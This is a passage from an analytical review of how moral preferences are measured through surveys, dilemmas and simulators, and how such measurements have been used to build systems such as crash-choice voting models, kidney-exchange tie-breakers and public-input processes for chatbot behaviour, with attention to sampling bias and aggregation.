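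Bialek and colleagues (2019) disputed the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had compared real and hypothetical versions in 2014 and 2015, before Bostyn and colleagues did so with mice as the victims and electric shocks as the harm. In a reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) maintained that people react differently to real and hypothetical dilemmas, though Bostyn has also called research on hypothetical judgement crucial to the field.

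Car surveys should not be corrected by assuming that people always become more willing to sacrifice the few in real life. Participants in the mouse experiment had nothing to lose by pressing the button, but a car buyer may be the person sacrificed, so self-interest could make buyers less willing. This would fit both Luzuriaga and colleagues' drivers and Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people are reluctant to buy the car they consider more moral.

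The purchase question could be tested with real but harmless stakes. For example, researchers could offer participants a discount on car hire and let them choose between two legal driving styles, one that leaves more room for cyclists and one that reaches the destination sooner. Participants would lose time or money through their choice, which would also affect other people on the road. Researchers would learn nothing about fatal dilemmas this way, but most of a car's decisions involve small risks of this kind.

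### Small samples and watchful researchers

The virtual-reality studies are not fully independent of one another. Sütfeld and Kallioinen and their colleagues worked at the same institute in Osnabrück, and two of its researchers, Peter König and Gordon Pipa, also co-wrote Bergmann and colleagues' study. Sütfeld also co-wrote Faulhaber and colleagues' study. Similar software and overlapping pools of participants could produce similar results that would not hold elsewhere. The Moral Machine is a useful check because it found the same general preference for the young with a different method and millions of participants.

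Laboratory samples have their own selection bias. Kallioinen and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and some received course credit. They excluded anyone prone to motion sickness or with a history of epilepsy or car-related trauma, for good ethical and medical reasons. But people who have been in a serious crash may have different views about which risks are acceptable, and a more realistic simulation would still miss the views of people who can't safely use the headset.

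Participants who know that a researcher is watching may act as they think they should. In their second experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues checked for this with a questionnaire that measures the tendency to give socially approved answers. People with higher scores made broadly similar decisions to the others, though there were hints that they favoured women slightly more and were less inclined to change lanes. This is mildly reassuring, but the questionnaire measures a stable personality trait, not the effect of being watched. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning people to decide alone or with someone in the room.

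Being watched is a special concern when the stakes seem real. In the mouse experiment, a participant might have pressed the button because they thought the researchers wanted it, or suspected that a university would not really hurt the animals. Either would make the choice less informative about what the person would do in private.

Sütfeld and colleagues found that hours spent playing video games had virtually no influence on decisions, so there is less reason to worry that frequent players treat virtual pedestrians as targets. Participants also reported that they could put themselves in the realistic situations more easily than in the written ones, with average ratings of 5.1 and 4.2 out of 7. This is some progress towards realism, but still far from making participants believe that a person is about to die.

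### Whether a machine should copy judgement or action

Suppose people say a car should protect pedestrians, but in a simulator they steer to protect themselves. We can't tell from this difference whether a machine should follow the statement or the action. The action isn't necessarily the driver's true value, because it could be a reflex, a mistake, or something the driver immediately regrets. The statement could be sincere or an attempt to make a good impression.

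Companies have time to deliberate when they write software, which is a reason to base it on people's reflective judgements. Kallioinen and colleagues also note that society may excuse human drivers for bad split-second decisions, an excuse that engineers don't have. If time pressure mostly adds errors, as it may have done in Sütfeld and colleagues' fastest condition, copying hurried drivers would build their errors into every car.

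How people act may also be good evidence of their values, because they may not know what matters to them until they face a decision. Someone who confidently says that only the number of people harmed matters might find it unbearable, at the wheel, to turn deliberately towards a person. That reaction could be new information about their values, as when people in Keswani and colleagues' interviews changed their minds while comparing patients. It could also be a feeling that makes sense for a driver, who has to live with having turned the wheel, but has no equivalent in a machine.

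Researchers can narrow down these explanations by asking people about their choices afterwards. If a driver says she mistook the child for an adult, her choice was an error. If she recognised both pedestrians and still stands by her choice after a day's thought, it is better evidence of a value. If she says she panicked and would want a car to do otherwise, a designer has little reason to copy her choice. Her explanation may be partly a justification after the fact, so it would help to have her also write a rule for the car, without reminding her of what she did.

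A choice that people endorse on reflection can still conflict with a principle that protects others. For example, the German drivers' preference for the young conflicts with the ethics commission's rule on age. Laboratory studies can show how stable and widespread that preference is, but the people being ranked may reasonably object to it no matter how many drivers share it.

Predicting behaviour requires a different measure. A company that needs to know whether passengers will switch off a safety feature should observe what they do, because passengers who morally approve of it may still disable it. It should ask for considered judgements when it decides what the feature ought to do.

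## How measured values have been used to build AI systems

Some researchers and companies have used people's answers to build or revise a system. They typically collect judgements, fit a model that predicts the choices of each person or group, combine the results, and then use them to write a rule or train software. Selection bias in the judgements carries through to the finished system. Designers also make choices at each later step, and how they combine conflicting judgements can affect the system's behaviour more than adding another million respondents would.

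### Averaging a million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million decisions by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a program that chooses between possible accidents. They meant it for emergencies in which a car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what to do.

The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the site's 20 characters, and how many there are in total. Like the linear models of kidney choices, it uses a separate set of weights for each visitor to turn these numbers into a score. If *x* and *z* are two outcomes and *β* is the visitor's list of weights, the model's formula for the visitor's choice is:

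P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Noothigattu and colleagues found the weights that made each visitor's choices most probable, then averaged each weight across all visitors. A car could then choose in an emergency by scoring the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picking the one with the highest score.

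They also proved that, for a model of this form, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under most of the common voting rules. These include plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The choice of voting rule therefore matters less than one might expect. But the proof applies to the single averaged model, and the averaging has already determined how disagreement is treated.

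Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether a young or an old person survives. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 65 put a weight of −1 on saving the young person and 35 put a weight of 3. The average is 0.65 × (−1) + 0.35 × 3 = 0.40, so the car saves the young person, although 65 voters tend to favor the old person. If the car instead followed a majority vote predicted from each voter's model, the 65 would choose the young person 16% of the time and the 35 almost always. The young person would get about 45% of the votes, so the car would save the old person.

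Averaging voters' weights can also shut out a minority, a concern raised by *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). If 60 voters put a weight of 1 on saving the young person and 40 put a weight of −1 on it, the average is 0.2, and the car saves the young person every time rather than 60% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging the individual models changed the result. The averaged model chose the same option as a Borda count of the individual models' votes in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging may change the result more often when the groups in a dilemma differ only in a contested trait such as age, because most dilemmas also involve other differences. The voters in this test were fitted models, so the 98.2% agreement isn't evidence that real visitors would have agreed with the car's choice.

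The individual models were weak because the average visitor had made only about 14 decisions. When a person gives fewer answers than the model has weights, many different sets of weights will usually fit their choices perfectly. In simulations with 20 features and 20 voters, the models found the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100.

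Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out, and random noise should. But the method may also introduce a systematic error. The model represents more predictable choices with larger weights, so a visitor who always saves the cat as a joke influences the average more than a thoughtful visitor who wavers.

An error in the averaged weight is more likely to change what the car does when the weight is close to zero. Moral Machine visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. Other things being equal, a car with a positive weight on youth would spare the younger group every time, whether visitors had done so 60% or 90% of the time. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was so small that a modest selection bias could reverse the decision in every car.

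Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a much smaller project that some of them worked on with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen of the people the decisions would affect: donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices. For copying individual judgement, many answers from each of a few dozen people who know the subject can be more useful than 14 answers from each of a million visitors.

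### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several combinations sometimes tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used answers from MTurk workers to break these ties.

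Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 workers to name four patient attributes that a policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age was mentioned most often, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Next came health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped the fourth, whether the patient had dependents, although it too had more mentions for than against (18 to 5). As a result, a patient with small children would have no advantage.

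Another 289 workers then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Participants chose the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

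To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score *p*:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*(*i*) / (*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*))

The most popular patient has a score of 1. The next, who is the same except for the cancer, has a score of 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the first over the second 1 / 1.236 = 81% of the time. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues consider it arguably the method's main limitation that it confuses how often people choose a patient with how much more they value saving that patient. For example, people may choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time without thinking the young one is worth nine times as much.

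Freedman and colleagues recognised the problem and tested whether it mattered. They replaced the scores with nearly equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The two sets can rank combinations of swaps differently. Suppose one combination would save one patient of the most popular type and one of the least popular, and another would save two patients of the second most popular type. The original scores give the first combination the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472, while the nearly equal weights give the second the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. But in simulations of an exchange over five years, the two sets matched patients in very similar proportions.

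The order of the patient types had a large effect on who was matched. The software found matches for about 62% of patients with or without the survey weights. Without the weights, every type of patient did about equally well, but with them the most popular type was matched nearly twice as often as the least popular. The difference arose among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient. Sampling error in the exact weights would therefore have mattered little here, but an error that changed the order, or a different choice of attributes, could have greatly changed these patients' chances of a match.

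Freedman and colleagues never used the weights to choose between helping one patient and helping two, because they hadn't asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. They present the system as a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights in a real exchange. Doctors, patients and donors would have to take part first, and "age" would need more than two values. Answers to difficult kidney comparisons also change from one session to the next, which is another reason for caution.

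### Choosing a policy for hospital beds

Designers can also ask people to compare whole policies. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues did this in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) for a hospital with too few intensive-care beds for its COVID-19 patients. They created 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time, and used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate the results of each. Participants saw outcomes such as the number of life-years saved and the chance that patients in each of six age groups would get a bed.

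The simulation ensured that every option was achievable. An ordinary conjoint experiment might have offered a policy that gave more beds to every age group even though there were no more beds.

The study's main purpose was to test a way of choosing questions. An algorithm keeps track of all the weights consistent with a person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It recommends the policy whose lowest possible value to that person is highest. Suppose someone's weight on saving life-years could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, with the rest on equal access. Policy A scores 0.9 for life-years and 0.3 for access, and policy B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A is worth between 0.54 and 0.72 to this person and B between 0.63 and 0.66, so the algorithm recommends B. It picks each new question to raise this guaranteed minimum as much as possible, whatever the person answers.

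Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 MTurk workers and kept 193 after checking their answers. Each worker answered ten questions chosen by an algorithm and ten chosen at random, then compared the policies that the two sets of answers led to. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. This is fairly good evidence that better questions can improve a recommendation without a larger sample.

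The study doesn't show which policy a hospital should adopt. Of the 193 participants, 128 gave a series of answers to the algorithm's questions that nobody else gave, and the method finds a policy for each person without specifying how to combine conflicting preferences. The sample was also poorly suited to the subject, because the policies ranked patients by age but 78% of participants were under 40 and none was over 69. Nearly half said they worked in healthcare, which could be because the study interested healthcare workers or could be another case of false answers on MTurk.

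### Public input for language models

A self-driving car chooses among a few actions, but a chatbot can write almost anything, so designers can't list every outcome and give it a weight. They can instead write principles for the model to follow or train it on people's choices between replies. Collective Constitutional AI, an early project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, took the first approach. Members of the public proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the resulting principles. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets record people's preferences between chatbot replies, which developers can use for training.

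OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports interviews with users of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic (2026) also published the first wave of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of the American public.

| Project | Who answered | What they did | What followed |
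|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, collective alignment | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries who could read English | Ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices | Some changes to the Model Spec, with others deferred or rejected |
| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries who accepted an invitation | Described their hopes and then their concerns to an AI interviewer | A new study of whether Claude improves users' wellbeing |
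| Anthropic, Public Record | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over from YouGov's online panel | Chose hopes, rated worries and said what government and industry should do | A baseline for later surveys |

OpenAI's project comes closest to taking people's answers all the way to an AI system. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In the later project, participants ranked replies without reading the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

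The 80% figure is encouraging, but it depends on both people's agreement with the Spec and the ranking model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied it, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the replies, so participants could object only to behaviour it thought to show them.

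The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

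Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. According to a summary by LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content and postponed allowing erotica, although participants supported both. Those decisions may well have been wise, but participants had only an advisory role, and recruiting more of them wouldn't have changed that.

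Anthropic's interviews had about 80 times as many participants as OpenAI's project but were less closely connected to any AI system. Everyone with a Claude account could take part during one week in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. The most common hope was to do better work by handing over routine tasks (18.8%), and the most common concern was unreliability (26.7%). Anthropic writes that the results inform how it builds Claude, but the clearest effects it describes are on its research. Anthropic had earlier tested the interview tool with 1,250 professionals.

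Regular chatbot users have mostly found chatbots useful, so they are a poor guide to what everyone thinks of AI. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that asking about hopes first may have made the interviews more positive. Some of the answers would be hard to get from a list of options. Many people began by talking about productivity and, when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, said they wanted more time with their families.

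The Public Record included people who don't use AI. YouGov filled quotas in each state on age, gender, education and race, and weighted the results to match the population. Because unequal weights reduce precision, the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 27,000 people, with a reported margin of error of ±0.6 points. Like most margins of error, this one doesn't account for selection bias.

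The survey also suggests that a company that asked only its most frequent users could misjudge public opinion on some questions but not others. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Nearly two thirds of them called themselves early adopters, compared with 30% of the public, and they were less worried than the public about every harm listed. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71% of all Americans.

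### Whether popularity makes a rule right

Even a perfect measurement of what people want would not settle whether a machine should do it. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the Moral Machine's results as a benchmark, because this would measure how closely a program matches survey answers and treat those answers as a proxy for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible", which isn't the same as ethical. It adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was an ethical choice, so the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor grounded in ethics.

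Noothigattu and colleagues argue that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so designers who need an answer can combine people's opinions instead. They quote an earlier suggestion that doing so may produce better moral decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works if people's mistakes are independent and each person is more often right than wrong. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority is wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and adding people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

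The Moral Machine's weights show how strongly visitors favoured certain victims, not how much utility a choice would produce. A high weight on doctors, for example, is no evidence that a doctor has more to lose by dying than a homeless person does. This is a problem for a utilitarian defence of the voting system as a way of maximising overall utility. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* considers that defence and notes that classical utilitarianism requires an action to maximise total net expected utility.

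Germany's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features would be hard for such a system to follow. Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to fall back on the voters' choice whenever the principles don't settle a case. This would work for a principle that requires a certain action, such as staying on the road, but the German rule prohibits using certain information. If a child is in one lane and an old man is in the other, the rule doesn't determine which one to spare, so the system would fall back on the voters' weights, which depend on age even though the rule prohibits using it.

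To comply, the designers would have to remove age, gender, fitness and status before fitting the model. The 20 character counts would then shrink to a count of people and a count of animals, and much of what the Moral Machine measured would not affect the car's decisions.

It isn't clear that the public disagrees with the German commission, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat young and old equally when given that option. A designer who wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide whether that result or the Moral Machine's represented it.

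Awad and colleagues reply that policymakers need to know what the public thinks but need not follow it. For example, a government that keeps the German rule would benefit from knowing that many people's first reaction is to save the child, so that it can explain the rule before an accident happens. Johnston and colleagues similarly argue that comparing official guidelines with people's judgements helps policymakers deal with conflicts between the two.

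This is a good defence of conducting the survey, but it doesn't justify the voting system that Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan from the Moral Machine team helped to design, because that system would have the car act directly on the combined opinions. The commission could read the results and still reject them for a reason no respondent had considered, whereas the car would follow the weights.

### How much evidence each use requires

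A designer who only wants a list of concerns needs the least evidence. If 5% of people hold a concern and would mention it when asked, 59 interviews give a 95% chance of hearing it. If volunteers are only a fifth as likely to mention it, 299 interviews give the same chance. Joke answers do little harm at this stage because readers can discard them. Asking open questions and making sure that the people the system will affect can take part are more important. For example, interviewing more healthy MTurk workers would not reliably reveal what kidney patients worry about.

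Ranking concerns takes more evidence, because a bias that affects one concern more than another can reverse their order. In Anthropic's Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about losing jobs to it, and 46% about becoming dependent on it for thinking. Among people who didn't use it, both figures were 16 points higher, at 70% and 62%, so the order was the same. A skewed sample can therefore be good enough to rank concerns when the gaps are wide and the order holds in every large subgroup. A gap of two or three points in a volunteer sample is very weak evidence of the order.

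A numerical weight needs much stronger support, since it determines how much of one good the system will give up to get more of another. The sample should resemble the people the decision affects, and the questions should cover the trade-offs the system will face. The designer should also check that the weights predict choices that weren't used to estimate them, and that they stay about the same when the same people answer again. Before collecting this evidence, the designer should run the system with several plausible sets of weights, as Freedman and colleagues did, because rough weights are enough if the system's decisions hardly change.

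Claiming a public mandate for a rule requires the most evidence. A company would need a probability sample of the people who will live under the rule, with a high enough response rate. It would have to tell them the rule and its costs, let them reject the distinction altogether, and report the share who support the rule. OpenAI's project falls well short of this standard, as the company largely admits. It didn't ask participants about the final changes, and it doubts that a process with so many automated parts is legitimate enough.

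Approval in a survey doesn't authorise a company to act, because respondents can't hold the company to what they told it or remove the people who interpreted their answers. In the Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. A company that pays for a survey, interprets it and decides which results to act on therefore has weak grounds for claiming that the public has approved its rules.

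## When a large unrepresentative sample should come first

At the start of a project, designers often don't know which features of a situation people care about. For an automated car, these might include a pedestrian's age, the number of people in danger, whether a cyclist wears a helmet, and dozens more. Few projects can afford to test them all in representative samples. A cheap study of volunteers could narrow the list, and designers could then spend most of the budget on measuring the remaining features well.

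*Online experiment looks at "who driverless cars should kill"*, a 2016 post on the sociology blog Legally Sociable, briefly makes this argument about the Moral Machine. The blogger wondered how the experiment would handle self-selection among participants, but thought that a large and less representative sample might be more desirable early in research on driverless cars, "just to get some idea of what people are thinking". Awad and colleagues take a similar view of their strongest results. They suggest that policymakers treat the preferences for sparing humans, larger groups and the young at least as "essential topics", but warn them not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

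### What the same money buys

A designer can choose between samples by comparing their expected squared error (squared systematic error plus variance) for whatever the project needs to estimate. For a single percentage, a small probability sample is often more accurate than a large volunteer sample. If the volunteer sample has a systematic error of *b*, a random sample of *n* people is more accurate than any number of volunteers once *n* exceeds 0.25 / *b*². That is 100 people if the systematic error is 5 percentage points, and 2,500 if it is 1.

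A large unrepresentative sample can be the better starting point when there are many things to measure. Suppose a carmaker has $150,000 and 60 candidate factors to test. It can build a website that attracts 120,000 volunteers, or pay a polling firm $40 per interview for a probability sample of 3,750 people. Either way, each person judges 13 dilemmas. A dilemma with more than about six factors is hard to read, so each factor varies in only a tenth of the dilemmas. The 60 factors form 1,770 pairs, and both factors in a given pair vary in one dilemma out of 118. Assume that the volunteer sample has a systematic error of 5 points when estimating a percentage and 2 points when estimating an effect, and that the survey has none.

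| What the carmaker wants to know | Typical error of the survey | Typical error of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one country that supports a rule | 0.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Average effect of each factor in one country | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Average effect of each factor in each of 30 countries | 7.8 points | 2.4 points |
| How much the effect of one factor depends on another | 9.8 points | 2.7 points |

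The survey is more accurate for both questions about a single country's averages, although the website has 32 times as many respondents. It would still be more accurate if refusals gave it a systematic error of 1 point. The website is better for comparing 30 countries, because the survey would have only 125 people in each, and for measuring how factors combine, because the survey would collect only about 413 decisions on each pair. A long list of factors is therefore not enough to justify starting with volunteers, but the case is much stronger if the designer also wants to compare many countries or find out how the factors combine.

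The website's advantage depends on many people taking part, and the Moral Machine's popularity was partly luck. If only 12,000 people came, the typical error for combinations would rise from 2.7 points to 5.9. Paying 120,000 panel members $12 an hour for ten minutes each would make turnout more certain, but it would cost $240,000 before the platform's fees.

### A programme in three stages

Suppose the carmaker does want to study combinations, so it opens the website. It then tests six factors in representative surveys in five countries, and two of those factors in a driving simulator. The prices are again invented.

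| Study | Factors | Participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer website | 60 | 120,000 | $150,000 |
| Representative surveys in five countries | 6 | 10,000 at $40 each | $400,000 |
| Driving simulator | 2 | 200 at $300 each, plus $100,000 for equipment | $160,000 |
| Total | | | $710,000 |

All six factors vary in every survey dilemma, so each country provides 26,000 decisions about each factor. To collect as many decisions about each of the 60 factors, the polling firm would have to interview ten times as many people, which would cost $4 million. Testing every factor in the simulator, with two factors per group of 200 people, would cost another $1.9 million. The total of $5.9 million is more than eight times the cost of the staged programme. Measuring every pair of factors with equal precision in the surveys would require 1.18 million interviews and cost $47 million.

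The staged programme saves money by collecting much weaker evidence about the 54 factors it drops. Suppose each important factor it misses would cost the carmaker $1.3 million in later redesign. If each dropped factor has a 2% chance of being important, the expected loss is about $1.4 million, and the staged programme is still much cheaper. If the chance is above about 7%, testing everything at full quality costs less.

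### Dropping a factor that matters

Keeping an unimportant factor is a cheaper mistake. Adding a seventh factor to the surveys would require about a sixth more interviews to keep the same precision, which would cost $67,000. That is worth paying if the factor has more than about a 5% chance of mattering, since 5% of $1.3 million is $65,000. The carmaker should therefore drop a factor only when it is fairly sure the factor is unimportant.

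A narrow confidence interval doesn't provide that assurance. Suppose a factor matters if its effect is at least 5 points, and the website's estimate is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.5. If the volunteers' systematic error is typically 2 points in either direction, there is still about a 7% chance that the true effect is 5 points or more, so the carmaker should keep the factor. If more than six factors should be kept on this basis, leaving some out to stay within the survey budget would probably cost more than it saved.

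The calculation fails for factors that matter mainly to people who rarely visit the website. Suppose 20% of the public have difficulty walking, and whether a pedestrian moves slowly has an effect of 0.40 on these people's choices but none on anyone else's. The average effect in the population is 0.08, which is large enough to matter. If people with difficulty walking make up 2% of the website's visitors, the estimate will be 0.008, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.013. The carmaker would confidently drop the factor, and the mistake would go uncorrected because neither the surveys nor the simulator would include that factor.

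A large sample can help prevent this if the researchers know whom to look for. Even 2% of 120,000 visitors is 2,400 people, who would make about 3,120 decisions involving slow pedestrians. An effect of 0.40 would be obvious if the researchers analysed this group separately, but they could do so only if the website had asked visitors about their mobility. The carmaker could also reserve one or two of the six places in the surveys for factors that organisations of disabled or older people consider important, whatever the website's results.

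### Conditions for starting with volunteers

Volunteers are a reasonable starting point when the designer can undo a mistake. A company choosing questions for its next survey can add a factor the following year, but it can't easily change how thousands of cars behave after it has sold them. The study should also vary the factors at random, because a skewed sample usually distorts estimates of their effects less than it distorts percentages. It should attract at least some people from every group that the machine will affect, and record enough about them to analyse the groups separately. The company should set aside money for a representative follow-up before the study's website opens.

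A company should not start with a large unrepresentative sample if the results will go straight into a product as numerical weights, because that use needs some of the strongest evidence. The Moral Machine varied its factors at random and reached people in most countries, so it was a good way to find topics for further study. The proposal to let cars act on its visitors' averaged weights was made without that further study.

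Volunteers are also a poor choice when the people affected are mostly offline, as they might be for a system that allocates home care to people in their eighties. Recruiting more volunteers through a website would still leave most of these people out.

The subject can also determine who takes part. Suppose a chatbot company uses a website to survey the public on how its product should discuss abortion. If 10% of the public have very strong views and are ten times as likely as others to respond, they will make up 53% of the respondents. The results could then depend on which campaign shared the link more widely. A question about how much room a car should leave a cyclist would probably attract a less extreme group, although cycling clubs might share that link too.

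### Which of the Moral Machine's results held

The argument for starting with volunteers is stronger if later studies confirm what the volunteers chose. One of the better checks is a Swedish survey by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024). They invited 2,500 members of a standing online panel, stratified by sex, age and education, and analysed the answers of the 1,317 who judged at least one dilemma. They describe the sample as representative, and it was close to the population on age and sex but somewhat better educated. The survey ran in spring 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting data, so it was a parallel check rather than a planned follow-up.

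In each dilemma, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car that carries one to five passengers. The car can hit the rock, which kills the passengers, or swerve and kill one to five pedestrians. Habla and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were adults crossing properly, adults crossing on a red light, or 10-year-old children crossing properly.

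Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether people still prefer certain victims when they can choose an impartial rule. In each question, their 102 participants from Prolific could save either of two people or choose the one impartial rule offered. Depending on the question, that rule had the car ignore who the people were and stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

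*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan about the cars they would buy. It also listed 13 studies of whether people want cars to save the larger number of people, two of which used data from the Moral Machine website.

| Preference in the Moral Machine | Later or separate evidence | How well it held |
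|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | Ten of the other 11 studies listed by Takaguchi and colleagues found it, at least for larger differences in number; 64% to 67% of Swedish choices saved the larger group | Well, as an average |
| The young | Swedes spared pedestrians in 89% of choices if they were children and 78% if they were adults; 59% of choices in Paulo and colleagues' study saved the child when an impartial rule was available | Direction held; support for a rule is uncertain |
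| People crossing legally | Swedes spared pedestrians in 78% of choices if they crossed properly and 61% if they crossed on red | Well |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Swedes spared pedestrians in 78% of choices when everyone was an adult and no one was to blame | Direction held; strength did not |
| High status | 74% of choices in Paulo and colleagues' study were for an impartial rule | Poorly, as a rule |
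| Women | 90% of choices in Paulo and colleagues' study were for an impartial rule | Poorly, as a rule |

The preferences for larger groups and for people crossing legally were the most consistent across studies. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine, in which participants were also more likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who was breaking traffic rules. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, participants became more willing to sacrifice a passenger as the number of pedestrians rose, whether they imagined themselves as the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The exception in Takaguchi and colleagues' list is a study of 580 people in China, who had no clear preference between saving the most people and saving the car's occupants.

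The Swedish survey also found that about two thirds of choices saved the larger group, but only 20% of respondents did so every time they could. Habla and colleagues estimate that the average respondent wanted the car to spare a lone adult pedestrian unless it carried about four passengers, or two if the pedestrian had crossed on red. An engineer who knew only the average effect of group size would have missed this threshold. For a lone child, the estimate was six passengers, which is less reliable because no dilemma included more than five. When no one was to blame, each pedestrian after the first counted about as much as a passenger.

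The Swedish result is good evidence of which way age shifts people's choices. Replacing adults with children halved the share of choices that killed the pedestrians, from 22% to 11%. It doesn't show that Swedes want a rule about age, because participants had no option to ignore age. Paulo and colleagues offered that option, and their participants chose it much less often for age (41%) than Bigman and Gray's did. Paulo and colleagues suggest that naming a specific rule, instead of offering to treat people "equally", explains the difference. But with 102 people, the 95% confidence interval around 41% could extend to about 50%, and the sample wasn't representative.

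The largest discrepancy concerns pedestrians and passengers. Part of the Swedish figure of 78% could reflect reluctance to swerve, because sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course. The Moral Machine varied these two features separately and found a weak preference for each. The Swedish dilemmas also varied fewer other features, so a weak preference could more easily decide the choice. The preference between pedestrians and passengers was also the only one whose direction or rank changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data, so a carmaker that followed the evidence would have made it one of the first questions to test in a representative survey.

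Evidence about countries is harder to interpret. Takaguchi and colleagues found that most British participants wanted to buy a car that saved the most lives or their own family, while Japanese participants preferred one that saved pedestrians. They write that the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster had a stronger preference for pedestrians, but Awad and colleagues report that all three clusters had this preference to about the same extent. The British and Japanese participants came from different platforms and were asked about buying a car, so we can't tell from their answers whether the Moral Machine missed a national difference.

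National differences may matter less in ordinary traffic. To keep their project manageable, Awad and colleagues made every death certain. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, instead studied how nearly 11,000 people in eight countries would position a self-driving car in its lane, which affects both the chance of an accident and who would be harmed. Preferences were very similar across the countries. With about 1,400 people per country, the study could have missed small differences. It also doesn't contradict the Moral Machine's clusters, because choosing whom to hit is a different task. But it suggests that disagreement about crashes among visitors to a website isn't enough reason for a company to assume that cars need different driving styles in different countries.

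### Publicity and missing follow-ups

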